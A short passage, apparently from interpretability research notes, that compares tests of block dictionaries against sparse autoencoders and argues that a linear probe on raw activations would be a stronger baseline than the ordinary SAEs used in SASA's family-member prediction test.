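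No test of block dictionaries has yet been as demanding as the harmful-request test. SASA's test of predicting family members used ordinary SAEs as the baseline, and a linear probe on the raw activations would be much harder to beat.
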